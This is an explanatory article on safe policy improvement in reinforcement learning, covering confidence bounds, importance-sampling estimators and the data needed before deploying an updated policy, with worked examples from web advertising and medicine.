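# Confidence levels for updated reinforcement learning policies before deployment, and the data they require

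## What is promised about an updated policy, and why before it runs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Usually a rule written by engineers or produced by earlier learning is already making those decisions, and the replacement the program proposes may be worse. Safe policy improvement is the study of methods that keep the old rule in use until recorded data show, at a confidence level fixed in advance, that the new one performs acceptably on average.

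By 2002, an algorithm called conservative policy iteration offered a guarantee of this general kind in theory. In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) found it impractical as a safeguard because, on a toy problem, it needed more data for a single policy change than his own methods needed to come close to the best available policy. He adds that the comparison is unfair because the older algorithm was not designed for that use. Much of the vocabulary below comes from his work.

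### One visitor, ten visits

One of the three problems on which Thomas tested his methods was web advertising. Each time a person visits a company's website, a program decides which advertisement to show. The *state* is what the site knows about the visitor at that moment, which in his experiment was a list of ten numbers. The *action* is the choice between two broad classes of advertisement. The *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site then updates its description of the visitor, and the next visit starts from the new state.

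A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might show a certain kind of visitor the first class of advertisement 70% of the time and the second class 30%. A *trajectory* is the recorded history of one visitor, with all its states, actions and rewards. Thomas cut trajectories off at ten visits because few people came back more often than that. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, adds the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

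The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For convenience, we rescale the return so that the worst possible value is 0 and the best is 1. In the advertising example γ is 1, so the rescaled return is the number of clicks divided by ten. Adding up clicks over all the visits matters because a program that optimizes only for the next click can miss choices that lead to more clicks later.

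The *performance* of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy would produce. Thomas used a simulator fitted to data from a real company's site. In it, a policy that chose between the two classes with equal probability had a performance of 0.0027, or 27 clicks in ten thousand visits. A reasonable existing policy reached 0.0043, and a better one reached about 0.0050, roughly 15% more clicks than the existing policy. Most visitors never click under any of the three policies, so performance doesn't predict what a single visitor will do, and it takes a great many trajectories to tell a good policy from a bad one.

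The policy now in use is the *baseline*, and the new one that someone proposes to put in its place is the *candidate*.

### The guarantee, exactly

The user picks two numbers. One is the *performance floor*, written ρ⁻ ("rho-minus"), the lowest performance that the user will accept from an update. The other is δ (delta), the *failure probability*. The method takes these two numbers and the recorded data, and it either returns a policy or reports that it has found no solution, in which case the baseline stays. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call the method safe if

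Pr(the method returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ⁻) ≤ δ.

The guarantee must also hold for any choice of the method's internal settings. The performance floor is often an estimate of the baseline's performance, so the guarantee amounts to "probably no worse than now". A user who could accept a small loss would set the floor lower, and one who needs a clear gain to justify switching would set it higher.

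The probability in the formula refers to random variation in the records. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, makes this explicit by treating both the data and the resulting policy as random variables. Other visitors might have come, or they might have clicked differently, and the method might then have returned a different policy. The failure probability caps the share of these hypothetical repetitions in which the method returns a policy below the floor.

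Once the records are in, nothing random is left. Thomas gives the case of a researcher who computes, from a particular set of records, a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance. It would be wrong to tell the executive who asked for it that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. The true performance either is at least 0.8 or is not. What the researcher can claim is that the procedure yields a bound above the true performance in at most 5% of its uses. (There is a Bayesian alternative. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a criterion that puts a probability distribution over possible environments, given the records. That does attach a probability to one policy, but the number depends on the prior beliefs that went into the distribution.)

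The formula limits how often the method returns a bad policy, counting all the occasions on which it returns nothing. This is easily misread as a limit on how often the policies it does return are bad. Thomas proves the difference with a contrived method that reports "no solution" with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. This method satisfies the definition, but if the user sets the floor higher than any policy can reach, every policy it returns is below the floor.

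The same thing happens in less contrived cases. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates over the years, each on fresh records, and 900 of them are actually below the floor. With δ at 0.05, the tests may pass 45 of those 900. If they also pass 60 of the 100 good ones, then 45 of the 105 updates that reach users are bad, or 43%, even though the guarantee held throughout. How much an accepted update can be trusted therefore also depends on how many of the candidates were good and how often the test passes a good one. A method that always reports "no solution" is perfectly safe but useless, because it never accepts an update.

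"Safe" here also refers only to average return, so a policy can meet the floor while doing rare and serious harm to some of the people it deals with. The return also depends on how well the rewards are chosen, and Thomas concedes that a policy can improve by the formal measure and behave less desirably. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in this field, since other researchers use it for exploring hazardous surroundings without accident, or for systems that people can reliably interrupt. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extends the same form of guarantee to other aims in machine learning generally. The user defines an undesirable behaviour, such as discrimination, and the algorithm keeps its probability at or below δ.

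Papers differ in what they call the "confidence level". Thomas and colleagues and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) use the term for δ, whereas *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses it for 1 − δ. A "confidence level of 0.05" in one paper can therefore be the same requirement as 95% confidence in another. Below, δ is the failure probability and the confidence level is 1 − δ.

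### Why ask for evidence first

The most obvious reason to evaluate a policy before it runs is that a bad one does damage while running. Thomas's motivating case is a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, and an analysis of past cases might suggest a better one, but testing it on patients means accepting that some may die if the analysis was wrong. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives automated driving and personalised teaching as other settings where people want to know how a policy will perform before anyone uses it.

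Laroche and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, emphasize that a bad update can stay in use long after someone should have withdrawn it. Developers often send an update to many independent devices at once and cannot patch them quickly. In crop management or clinical tests, the outcome may take several years to appear. In both situations, the harm may be irreversible. This seems the stronger argument, because it also covers updates that are only moderately bad. It is weaker for a website, where clicks come in by the hour and an engineer can restore the old policy the same day. There the case for prior evidence is financial, and a company might reasonably prefer a small live trial.

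Evidence also helps good policies get deployed. Reinforcement learning algorithms depend on settings, such as step sizes, that take expertise to tune, and they have a reputation for being brittle. According to Thomas, people often decline to deploy the resulting policies for that reason, especially where a mistake would be expensive. If a sceptical manager can check a bound on a policy's performance, a good policy that would otherwise be rejected may be deployed.

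### Why an estimate alone is not enough

A candidate whose estimated performance beats the baseline may still be worse, because the estimate can be far off, particularly when the candidate behaves very differently from the policy that produced the data. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that earlier methods for evaluating a policy from other policies' records generally gave an estimate with no statement of its accuracy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) and *CoinDICE* (2020) both start from the premise that a high predicted value is not enough and that users need to know how low the true value might be.

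Searching for a candidate makes matters worse, because a learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best, which is usually due in part to luck. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true performance of exactly 0.50, the same as the baseline, and each runs for its own 600 trajectories, with a return of 0 or 1 for each trajectory. Each candidate's average return has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the estimates fall between 0.46 and 0.54. The highest will be about 0.55, which looks like a 10% improvement over the baseline even though that policy is no better.

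In experiments with few trajectories, Thomas and colleagues found that their search tended to choose a policy that it predicted would perform exceptionally well and pass the safety test easily, but that then failed the test on data held back from the search. Computing a confidence bound from the same records as the search does not solve this problem. If two bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 10%, and a search may try thousands of candidates. The acceptance procedure therefore sets some records aside for a single test.

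### The simplest test: run the candidate

How much data does a guarantee take? The easiest case to calculate is the one in which the candidate itself runs for n trajectories, independent of one another, with returns between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then states that with probability at least 1 − δ

ρ(candidate) ≥ (average of the n returns) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

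The right-hand side is a lower confidence bound. The test accepts the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Call the subtracted term ε (epsilon), the allowance for error. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3.0 and 2ε² is 0.005, so n is about 600. Other choices give these rounded numbers of trajectories:

| Allowance for error (ε) | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
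|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 230 | 345 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 920 | 1,380 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 34,500 |

In any column, an allowance five times smaller requires twenty-five times the data, because the formula squares ε. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% cuts the permitted failures to a fifth but requires only about 50% more data, because δ enters through a logarithm. A user who is short of data therefore saves little by settling for 90% confidence and much more by accepting a lower floor.

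The table understates the data needed to pass the test reliably. A candidate whose true performance is exactly 0.05 above the floor will pass the 600-trajectory test only about half the time, because its average return is roughly as likely to fall below the true value as to exceed it. Under the same inequality, a 95% chance of passing requires an ε of 0.025, and so about 2,400 trajectories. The user must also fix n beforehand, because checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the bound clears the floor is another way of selecting for luck.

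In another respect, the table overstates how much data is needed. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range and average of the returns. In the advertising example, the better policy beat the existing one by about 0.0006, and with ε that small the formula requires about 3.7 million visitors at 95% confidence. But clicks are so rare that returns hardly vary, and a later inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which Thomas reviews, also uses the observed variance. If clicks were independent, it would reach the same allowance with roughly 30,000 visitors and an equally strict guarantee.

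Even the version of this test that needs the least data exposes people to the candidate policy while it runs, whichever inequality is used. Suppose a return of 1 means that a patient recovers and 0 that the patient does not, and suppose the candidate is worse than the current treatment by 0.2. The test will very probably reject the candidate, but only after 600 patients have received it and about 120 fewer have recovered than would have under the current treatment. Where outcomes take years, the test takes years too. The baseline has often been running long enough that many of its trajectories are already recorded. The methods in this field use those records, reweighting each return by how much more or less likely the candidate was than the baseline to take the same actions.

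## Estimating an untried policy from past records

### Reweighting the recorded returns

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two advertisements, A or B, and picks between them with equal probability. Of 1,000 visitors, 500 saw A and 30 of those clicked, while the other 500 saw B and 10 clicked. A candidate policy would show A with probability 0.9. A would then appear 1.8 times as often as in the records (0.9 divided by 0.5) and B only 0.2 times as often, so each click on A should count as 1.8 clicks and each click on B as 0.2. That gives

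(30 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.056,

or 56 clicks per thousand visitors, against the 40 that the existing policy received. No visitor has yet met the candidate.

Statisticians call this reweighting *importance sampling*. *Off-policy evaluation* is estimating a policy's performance from records that other policies produced. The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, which is often the baseline.

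When an episode contains several decisions, the ratios multiply. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is a long product. Some of its factors come from the policy (how likely it was to take each action) and the rest from the environment (how likely each next state and reward was). Nobody knows the environment's factors, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

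w(τ) = Pr(τ | candidate) / Pr(τ | behaviour) = product over all steps t of π_c(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_c and π_b are the action probabilities of the candidate and behaviour policies. The *importance weight* is w(τ), the recorded return is G(τ), and their product is the *importance-weighted return*.

Its expected value is the candidate's performance. To see this, write the expectation as a sum over all trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce:

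Σ Pr(τ | behaviour) × [Pr(τ | candidate) / Pr(τ | behaviour)] × G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | candidate) × G(τ) = ρ(candidate).

The average of many importance-weighted returns is therefore an *unbiased* estimate, meaning it would be neither too high nor too low on average if the data collection were repeated many times. The derivation uses no model of the environment, and it doesn't require the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) emphasizes this second advantage because real records usually leave out some of that information.

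The method needs the probability with which the behaviour policy took each recorded action. A log that lists only the actions is missing the denominator of every ratio. If several behaviour policies produced the records, the probabilities for each trajectory must come from the policy that generated it. A later section covers what happens when someone has to guess these probabilities.

The behaviour policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. A hospital that has never given a drug has no records of its effects. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that the records need to cover only the situations the candidate would reach. This makes evaluating one policy easier than finding the best one.

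If the candidate policy takes an action that the records lack, the sum in the derivation loses some terms. Thomas and colleagues show in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate can then be too low on average but not too high, because rescaled returns are never negative and a missing trajectory counts as a return of 0, the worst possible. A lower confidence bound therefore remains valid, though it may be far below the policy's true expected return.

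### Twenty decisions instead of one

In a 20-decision episode, the behaviour policy still picks between two actions with equal probability at each decision, and the candidate picks one of them, the preferred action, with probability 0.9. Each decision multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the recorded action is the preferred one and by 0.2 otherwise. If all 20 recorded actions are the preferred one, the weight is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. If ten are, which is the most common case in the records, the weight is about 0.00004. The average weight is exactly 1, but only about 2% of the trajectories have a weight above 1.

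These extremes arise because the recorded trajectories rarely resemble those the candidate policy would produce. In 68% of its trajectories, the candidate would take the preferred action at least 18 times, but only about one in 5,000 recorded trajectories has that many.

If the return has little to do with the weight, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by roughly the mean squared weight. Each decision contributes a factor of ½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64 to that mean, so over 20 decisions it reaches 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. About 20,000 records would then be as informative as one direct trial of the candidate. Matching the 600 direct trials calculated earlier, for an allowance of 0.05 at 95% confidence, would take about 12 million records.

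With far fewer records, the estimate is usually too low and looks more precise than it is. A sample of 1,000 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing none with 18 or more preferred actions. The sample then lacks the large weights and the variance they would have added.

### Cutting off the extreme values

A confidence bound has to allow for large weights that could have appeared in the records but did not. Hoeffding's inequality does this by multiplying its margin of error by the largest possible value. In the 20-step example that value is 127,000 instead of 1, and with a million records the margin at 95% confidence is about 156. Subtracting this margin from the estimate gives a useless lower bound, because the quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1.

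Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the observed variance, does better because it divides the largest possible value by n instead of √n. But even with a million records, the term containing that value is about 1.1, which is more than the whole scale.

Thomas and colleagues solved this problem in 2015 by capping the data. Choose a cut-off c and replace every importance-weighted return above c with c itself. Capping can only lower the expected value, so any lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance. The largest possible value is now c, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

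ρ(candidate) ≥ (average of the capped values) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ),

where V is the sample variance of the capped values. The version in the paper also allows a different cut-off for each trajectory, which helps when the records come from several behaviour policies.

A high cut-off makes the second term large, while a low one discards too much of the average. The best compromise depends on the data, but the inequality holds only if c is fixed without looking at the values it is applied to. Thomas and his coauthors therefore use one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the c that maximizes the predicted bound, then compute the actual bound on the rest. They acknowledge that this split is ad hoc, and Thomas's dissertation uses one fifth instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an alternative to capping, a 2024 method that smooths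 the weights logarithmically and whose bounds hold for choosing among policies as well as for evaluating one.

### A simulated car and a company website

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from a mediocre policy and evaluated a somewhat altered one. The largest possible importance-weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the records was only about 316. The average was 0.191. From the same records, four inequalities gave these 95% lower bounds:

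| Inequality | How it treats extreme values | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest value in the records | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | Chosen cut-off | 0.154 |

Anderson's inequality, from 1969, uses all the observed values, sorted by size. It doesn't depend on the largest possible value, which is around a billion, but it applies only when a single behaviour policy produced all the records. The best cut-off for the new bound was around 100. With that cut-off, the second term in the formula lowers the bound by less than 0.01, and the bound is about a fifth below the estimate overall.

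The second test used a simulator fitted to the website of a Fortune 50 company, with up to 20 visits per person. (The advertising figures earlier came from a later version with another company's data and ten visits.) The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086, about 12% more. With two million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound on the candidate was 0.077, just above the existing policy's rate. The paper notes that such a small guaranteed gain might not repay the cost of switching. Three million more trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5%. Another million, collected by running the candidate in the simulator, raised it slightly further, to a value printed as 0.81, presumably a slip for 0.081. Hoeffding's inequality never produced a bound above −22.

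These results are encouraging for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but not for a hospital department with several hundred patients a year. Still, the amount of data needed depends heavily on the problem. In the later ten-visit version, Thomas obtained a bound of 0.00447 from only 100,000 trajectories, which was above the existing policy's 0.00432. The episodes in that version were half as long, and he used a less variable estimator in place of the basic one.

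Given a floor, the formula can also be solved for δ, which yields the confidence that the candidate clears that floor. Plotting this confidence for every possible floor lets a manager see the risk of a small loss next to the chance of a large gain. The plot is useful for discussion, but the stated guarantee no longer holds if the manager picks the most flattering point after seeing it, because that choice depends on the data.

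### Two approximate bounds

The capped bound holds for any distribution of the data, but this generality makes it conservative. Two standard methods give tighter bounds by making more assumptions.

Student's t-test assumes that the average of the importance-weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large n. The lower bound is then

(average) − t × s / √n,

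where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a table (about 1.645 for 95% confidence and a large sample). The range of the data plays no part in it.

The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It draws n values at random from the n importance-weighted returns, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages them. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results. A simple 95% lower bound would be the value that 5% of these averages fall below. Thomas and colleagues instead use the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which shifts that value to correct for bias and skewed data.

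To compare error rates, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. They counted a bound as an error if it was above the true mean. Over 100,000 trials, the capped bound was never above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. When Thomas repeated the comparison with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was somewhat above 5%.

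The capped bound's error rate is zero where 5% is allowed, so the bound is lower than it needs to be and a user needs more records. The t-test is cautious with small samples because, as in the 20-step example, a small sample usually misses the rare large values, so its average is too low.

However, the gamma distribution is a mild test. Its standard deviation was 0.7 times its mean, whereas for the weights in the 20-step example the ratio is about 140. The dissertation offers better evidence, because it measures error rates on actual importance-weighted returns in three simulated problems. In these problems too, the exact bounds were almost never wrong, and the t-test and BCa were wrong roughly 5% of the time, sometimes more.

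Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds by pointing out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa. They also argue that the exact bound assumes the environment stays the same, which in practice may be further from the truth than normality is. Their argument is reasonable for large samples, but a false assumption of normality can still do harm when the assumption about the environment is also false. A user who chooses an approximate bound gets an error rate of about δ, with no proof that it stays below δ.

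### Why long episodes need so much data

In the 20-step example the number of records per direct trial was 1.64 raised to the number of decisions. The same calculation for other candidates and episode lengths, again with a behaviour policy that picks each action half the time, gives:

| Candidate's probability of the preferred action | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
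| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 19 | 1,700 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 20,000 | 55 billion |

Even over 50 decisions, evaluating a candidate policy takes few past records if it departs only slightly from current practice. A much larger change would require more records than is practical to collect, which is a strong reason to change a policy in small steps.

Guo and colleagues prove that the variance can grow exponentially with episode length. In their example, an episode has H steps and two actions. The first action moves the system one step along an upper chain, and the second drops it into a lower chain, from which it cannot return. The only reward, 1, comes from taking the first action at the end of the upper chain. The candidate policy always takes the first action, so its performance is 1. The behaviour policy chooses between the actions at random, so it earns the reward with probability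 1 in 2ᴴ. The importance-weighted return is 2ᴴ when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the variance of the average over n episodes is (2ᴴ − 1)/n. With 20 steps, the behaviour policy needs about a million episodes on average to produce one success.

The theorem describes a worst case. The effective length can be much shorter, for example when both policies are built from multi-step routines called *options*, such as a robot's routine for reaching a doorway. If the policies differ only in which routine they select, and each routine lasts at least J steps, the weight depends only on the selections, and the worst case falls from 2ᴴ to 2 raised to the power H/J. If the candidate changes only one three-step routine that occurs once per episode, the weight contains only three ratios, however long the episode is.

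When every trajectory passes through a point where the distribution of states is the same under both policies, the weights from before that point are irrelevant to the rewards after it. In a simulated taxi problem, the passenger's starting place was random, so the taxi's position just after the pick-up did not depend on how it had driven there. Splitting the trajectories at the pick-up reduced the mean squared error about tenfold.

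One can also discard old weights without such a justification and accept some bias. Guo and colleagues show that this bias equals the covariance between the discarded weights and the rest of the estimate, and that the covariance can be estimated from the data. Their algorithm keeps the number of recent weights that minimizes the estimated total error. On a problem made of fifty nearly independent short episodes, modelled on repeated days of diabetes treatment, its error was at most a tenth of the other estimators' error. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) applies a similar idea to states, omitting from the weight those where the choice of action hardly matters. An estimated covariance is uncertain, though, so the exact guarantee no longer applies to the result.

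### Other estimators and the bias they admit

*Per-decision importance sampling* removes some variance for free. A click on a person's third visit cannot depend on which advertisement the site shows on the tenth, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to step t:

estimate from one trajectory = Σ over t of (product of the first t ratios) × γᵗ⁻¹ × rₜ.

This is still unbiased. Thomas designed a rescaled variant that never goes below zero and can be used with the capped bound. In his simulations, its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times smaller than that of ordinary importance sampling. He recommends it for exact bounds. It offers no improvement when the only reward comes at the end, as in the two-chain example.

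*Weighted importance sampling* divides the sum of importance-weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded return, and its mean squared error was often several orders of magnitude smaller. But the estimate is biased in small samples. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects the behaviour policy. As records accumulate, the estimate moves toward the candidate's performance. In the two-chain example, it is 0 until the first success appears and exactly 1 afterward, so this method too can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, as Guo and colleagues find.

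This bias matters most when the candidate is worse than the behaviour policy. Thomas combined a weighted per-decision estimator with BCa and got the tightest bounds of any method he tried. But when the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy and there were few trajectories, the error rate was well above 5%. In one such case, the average lower bound was above the candidate's true performance.

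He regards this as tolerable because the bound is still reasonable for the better of the two policies, so it rarely leads to the false conclusion that the candidate beats the behaviour policy. That defence works if the floor is at or above the behaviour policy's performance. If the user has set the floor lower, to permit a small loss, a candidate that performs below it can still pass because of the behaviour policy's results. Weighted estimators also lose the protection against missing actions described earlier. Trajectories absent from the records no longer count as zeros, so the estimate can be too high.

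*Doubly robust* estimators add a model that predicts returns. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

(model's prediction for the candidate) + (importance ratio) × (actual reward − model's prediction for the recorded action).

If the model predicts well, the bracket on the right is small and a large ratio does little harm. If the model is poor but the ratios are right, the correction removes the model's error on average, provided the model was fitted to other records. When both have to be estimated, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n to reach the smallest variance achievable without assuming a particular form for the model. Each error can therefore shrink fairly slowly. Guo and colleagues observe that in long episodes the combined estimate either keeps the high variance of the weights or relies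 almost entirely on the model, whose bias may be large.

*Marginalised* estimators replace the product of ratios with a single ratio for each step, which compares how often the candidate and the behaviour policy would be in a given state and take a given action there. If earlier actions do not affect later states in the 20-step example, each ratio is 1.8 or 0.2, with a mean square of 1.64 at every step, and the factor of 20,000 disappears. According to the survey, the lowest achievable variance under this approach grows polynomially with episode length instead of exponentially.

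This method requires a stronger assumption, that the recorded state contains everything that influences what follows. It also requires estimating the visiting frequencies, since no log contains them. The method cannot make up for missing data. In the two-chain example, the behaviour policy almost never reaches the end of the upper chain, so the single ratio there is as large as the product was.

*Model-based* estimators use counts from the records to estimate the probability of each next state and the average reward, then calculate how the candidate policy would perform in this reconstructed environment. They make good use of limited data because they can combine the first part of one trajectory with the last part of another if both pass through the same state. If the states omit something important, however, the estimate converges to a wrong value no matter how many records are added.

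### Intervals from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, compute a confidence interval for a candidate policy's performance using a model of the environment estimated from past records. They use the model to generate new data sets as if the behaviour policy had run again, re-estimate the candidate's performance from each one, and take the spread of the results as the margin of error. The method works with partial trajectories as well as complete ones. They prove that the probability that a 95% interval contains the true value approaches 95% as the amount of data grows to infinity, if the behaviour policy has some chance of covering everything the candidate does.

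Their simulations show what happens before that limit. In a problem with two states, ten steps and 100 trajectories, the 95% intervals from the new method had an average width of 1.36, against 1.53 for a bootstrap that resamples whole recorded trajectories. The two contained the true value about equally often (93% and 92%). The other problem was Cliff-walking, in which each move costs 1 point and falling off a cliff costs 50. The results there were less favourable:

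| Recorded trajectories | New method: share containing the true value | New method: average width | Whole-trajectory bootstrap: share | Whole-trajectory bootstrap: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Each share comes from 100 repetitions, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the 72% is far below the nominal 95%. That interval, computed from 50 trajectories, missed the true value in more than a quarter of repetitions even though it was hundreds of points wide. With 200 trajectories, the two methods gave equally wide intervals, but the older bootstrap was closer to its stated confidence. The new method's advantage in the first problem does not carry over to this one, and both problems are tiny compared with a real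 application. Neither interval deserves much trust at small sample sizes unless someone has checked its error rate on a similar problem.

When records are scarce, another option is to add artificial trajectories from a generative model, though these may be biased. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) averages the model's predicted returns over many artificial trajectories, then uses the real ones to estimate and subtract the model's error. To estimate a policy's average performance, it combines this correction with doubly robust estimation. The paper's second method gives intervals for patients or systems that start from one particular state, for which real records are especially scarce.

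They report correct coverage in simulations of inventory control, robotics and sepsis treatment and on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, with intervals no wider than those from real data alone. The guarantees hold either in the limit of large samples or, in finite samples, up to a small error. The real trajectories come from the behaviour policy, so the correction has to reweight them, and a candidate policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy remains hard to evaluate over long episodes.

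Some newer intervals hold for finite samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* highlights minimax value intervals, which come from solving an optimization problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses truncated doubly robust estimates to obtain a lower bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, never exceeds the true performance at any sample size. An analyst can therefore recompute the bound after every new record and stop as soon as it exceeds the performance floor. Stopping this way would invalidate a guarantee made for a fixed sample size.

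## The test that accepts or rejects an update

A lower confidence bound checks one candidate policy, but using the same trajectories to find the candidate and compute the bound would invalidate the bound. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues therefore search for a candidate using some of the trajectories and run a single test on the rest.

### One search, one test

The procedure has four steps:

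1. Set aside one fifth of the trajectories for the search and keep the other four fifths for the test.
2. Use the search trajectories to choose one candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance from the test trajectories.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Step 3 can use the capped bound, the t-test or the BCa bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues call the procedure "safe" when it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two, which are approximate.

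Any learning algorithm can carry out step 2, because the guarantee depends only on the test, though a poor search wastes the test records. Policies will pass more often if the search takes the test into account, so Thomas and colleagues designed a search that does. For each policy it considers, it uses the average and spread of the importance-weighted returns in the search trajectories to predict the lower bound for as many trajectories as the test set holds. Among the policies predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. If there are none, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

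Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, 200 for the search and 800 for the test, and the floor is 0.50. In the search trajectories, policy A's importance-weighted returns average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Policy B differs more from the baseline, and its returns average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 4. The t-test then gives these predicted bounds:

A: 0.62 − 1.645 × 1.5 / √800 = 0.53

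B: 0.70 − 1.645 × 4 / √800 = 0.47

The search chooses A because B, despite its higher estimate, would probably fail the test. If the formula used 200 instead of 800, the size of the test set, A's bound would be 0.45 and the search would reject a policy that is likely to pass.

The search uses weighted importance sampling to rank the policies predicted to pass the test. This estimator is biased, but the bias does not weaken the guarantee because it only affects which candidate is tested.

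### How two candidates can double the error rate

The doubling mentioned earlier, for two bad candidates tested on the same records, follows from a basic rule of probability. If each passes by luck with probability at most δ, then

Pr(at least one passes) = Pr(first passes) + Pr(second passes) − Pr(both pass) ≤ 2δ.

With δ at 0.05, the error rate reaches 10% if the records that make one policy look better than it is never do the same for the other. It is 9.75% if the two results are independent, and close to 5% if the policies are so similar that they pass or fail together. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst one. Statisticians call this increase in error from testing more than one policy the *multiple comparisons problem*.

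One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which works for a short list drawn up beforehand. Thomas and colleagues, however, search with an algorithm called CMA-ES, which samples a group of policies, moves towards the better ones and samples again. The policies have continuous parameters, and the ones the algorithm tries depend on the records, so the candidates can't be listed beforehand. Separate test records avoid the problem because only one candidate is tested on them.

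This protection lasts for only one test. If an engineer sees a candidate fail, adjusts the search in response and tests a new candidate on the same four fifths, the engineer has made a second comparison, and the test records have influenced the choice of candidate.

A larger organisation may have enough data to split it three ways. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe doing this for the websites of two banks. They trained a policy on visitors who had received targeted offers. After each pass of the learning algorithm, they computed a lower bound on a second set of visitors and kept the version with the highest bound so far. Choosing the highest bound inflates it, so they computed the final bound on a third set that had played no part in the choice. The second and third sets contained only visitors who had received random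 offers. These visitors accounted for about 20,000 of 200,000 visits at one bank and 250,000 of 4 million at the other, so most of the traffic could be used for learning but not for the test.

### Staying close to the old policy

With few search trajectories, the search tends to overfit, meaning that it picks the kind of lucky candidate described earlier. Thomas and colleagues counter this by limiting how far the candidate can move from the initial policy π₀. Instead of an arbitrary policy π, the search may return only a mixture:

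mixed policy(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π₀(a | s).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes some action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever π is.

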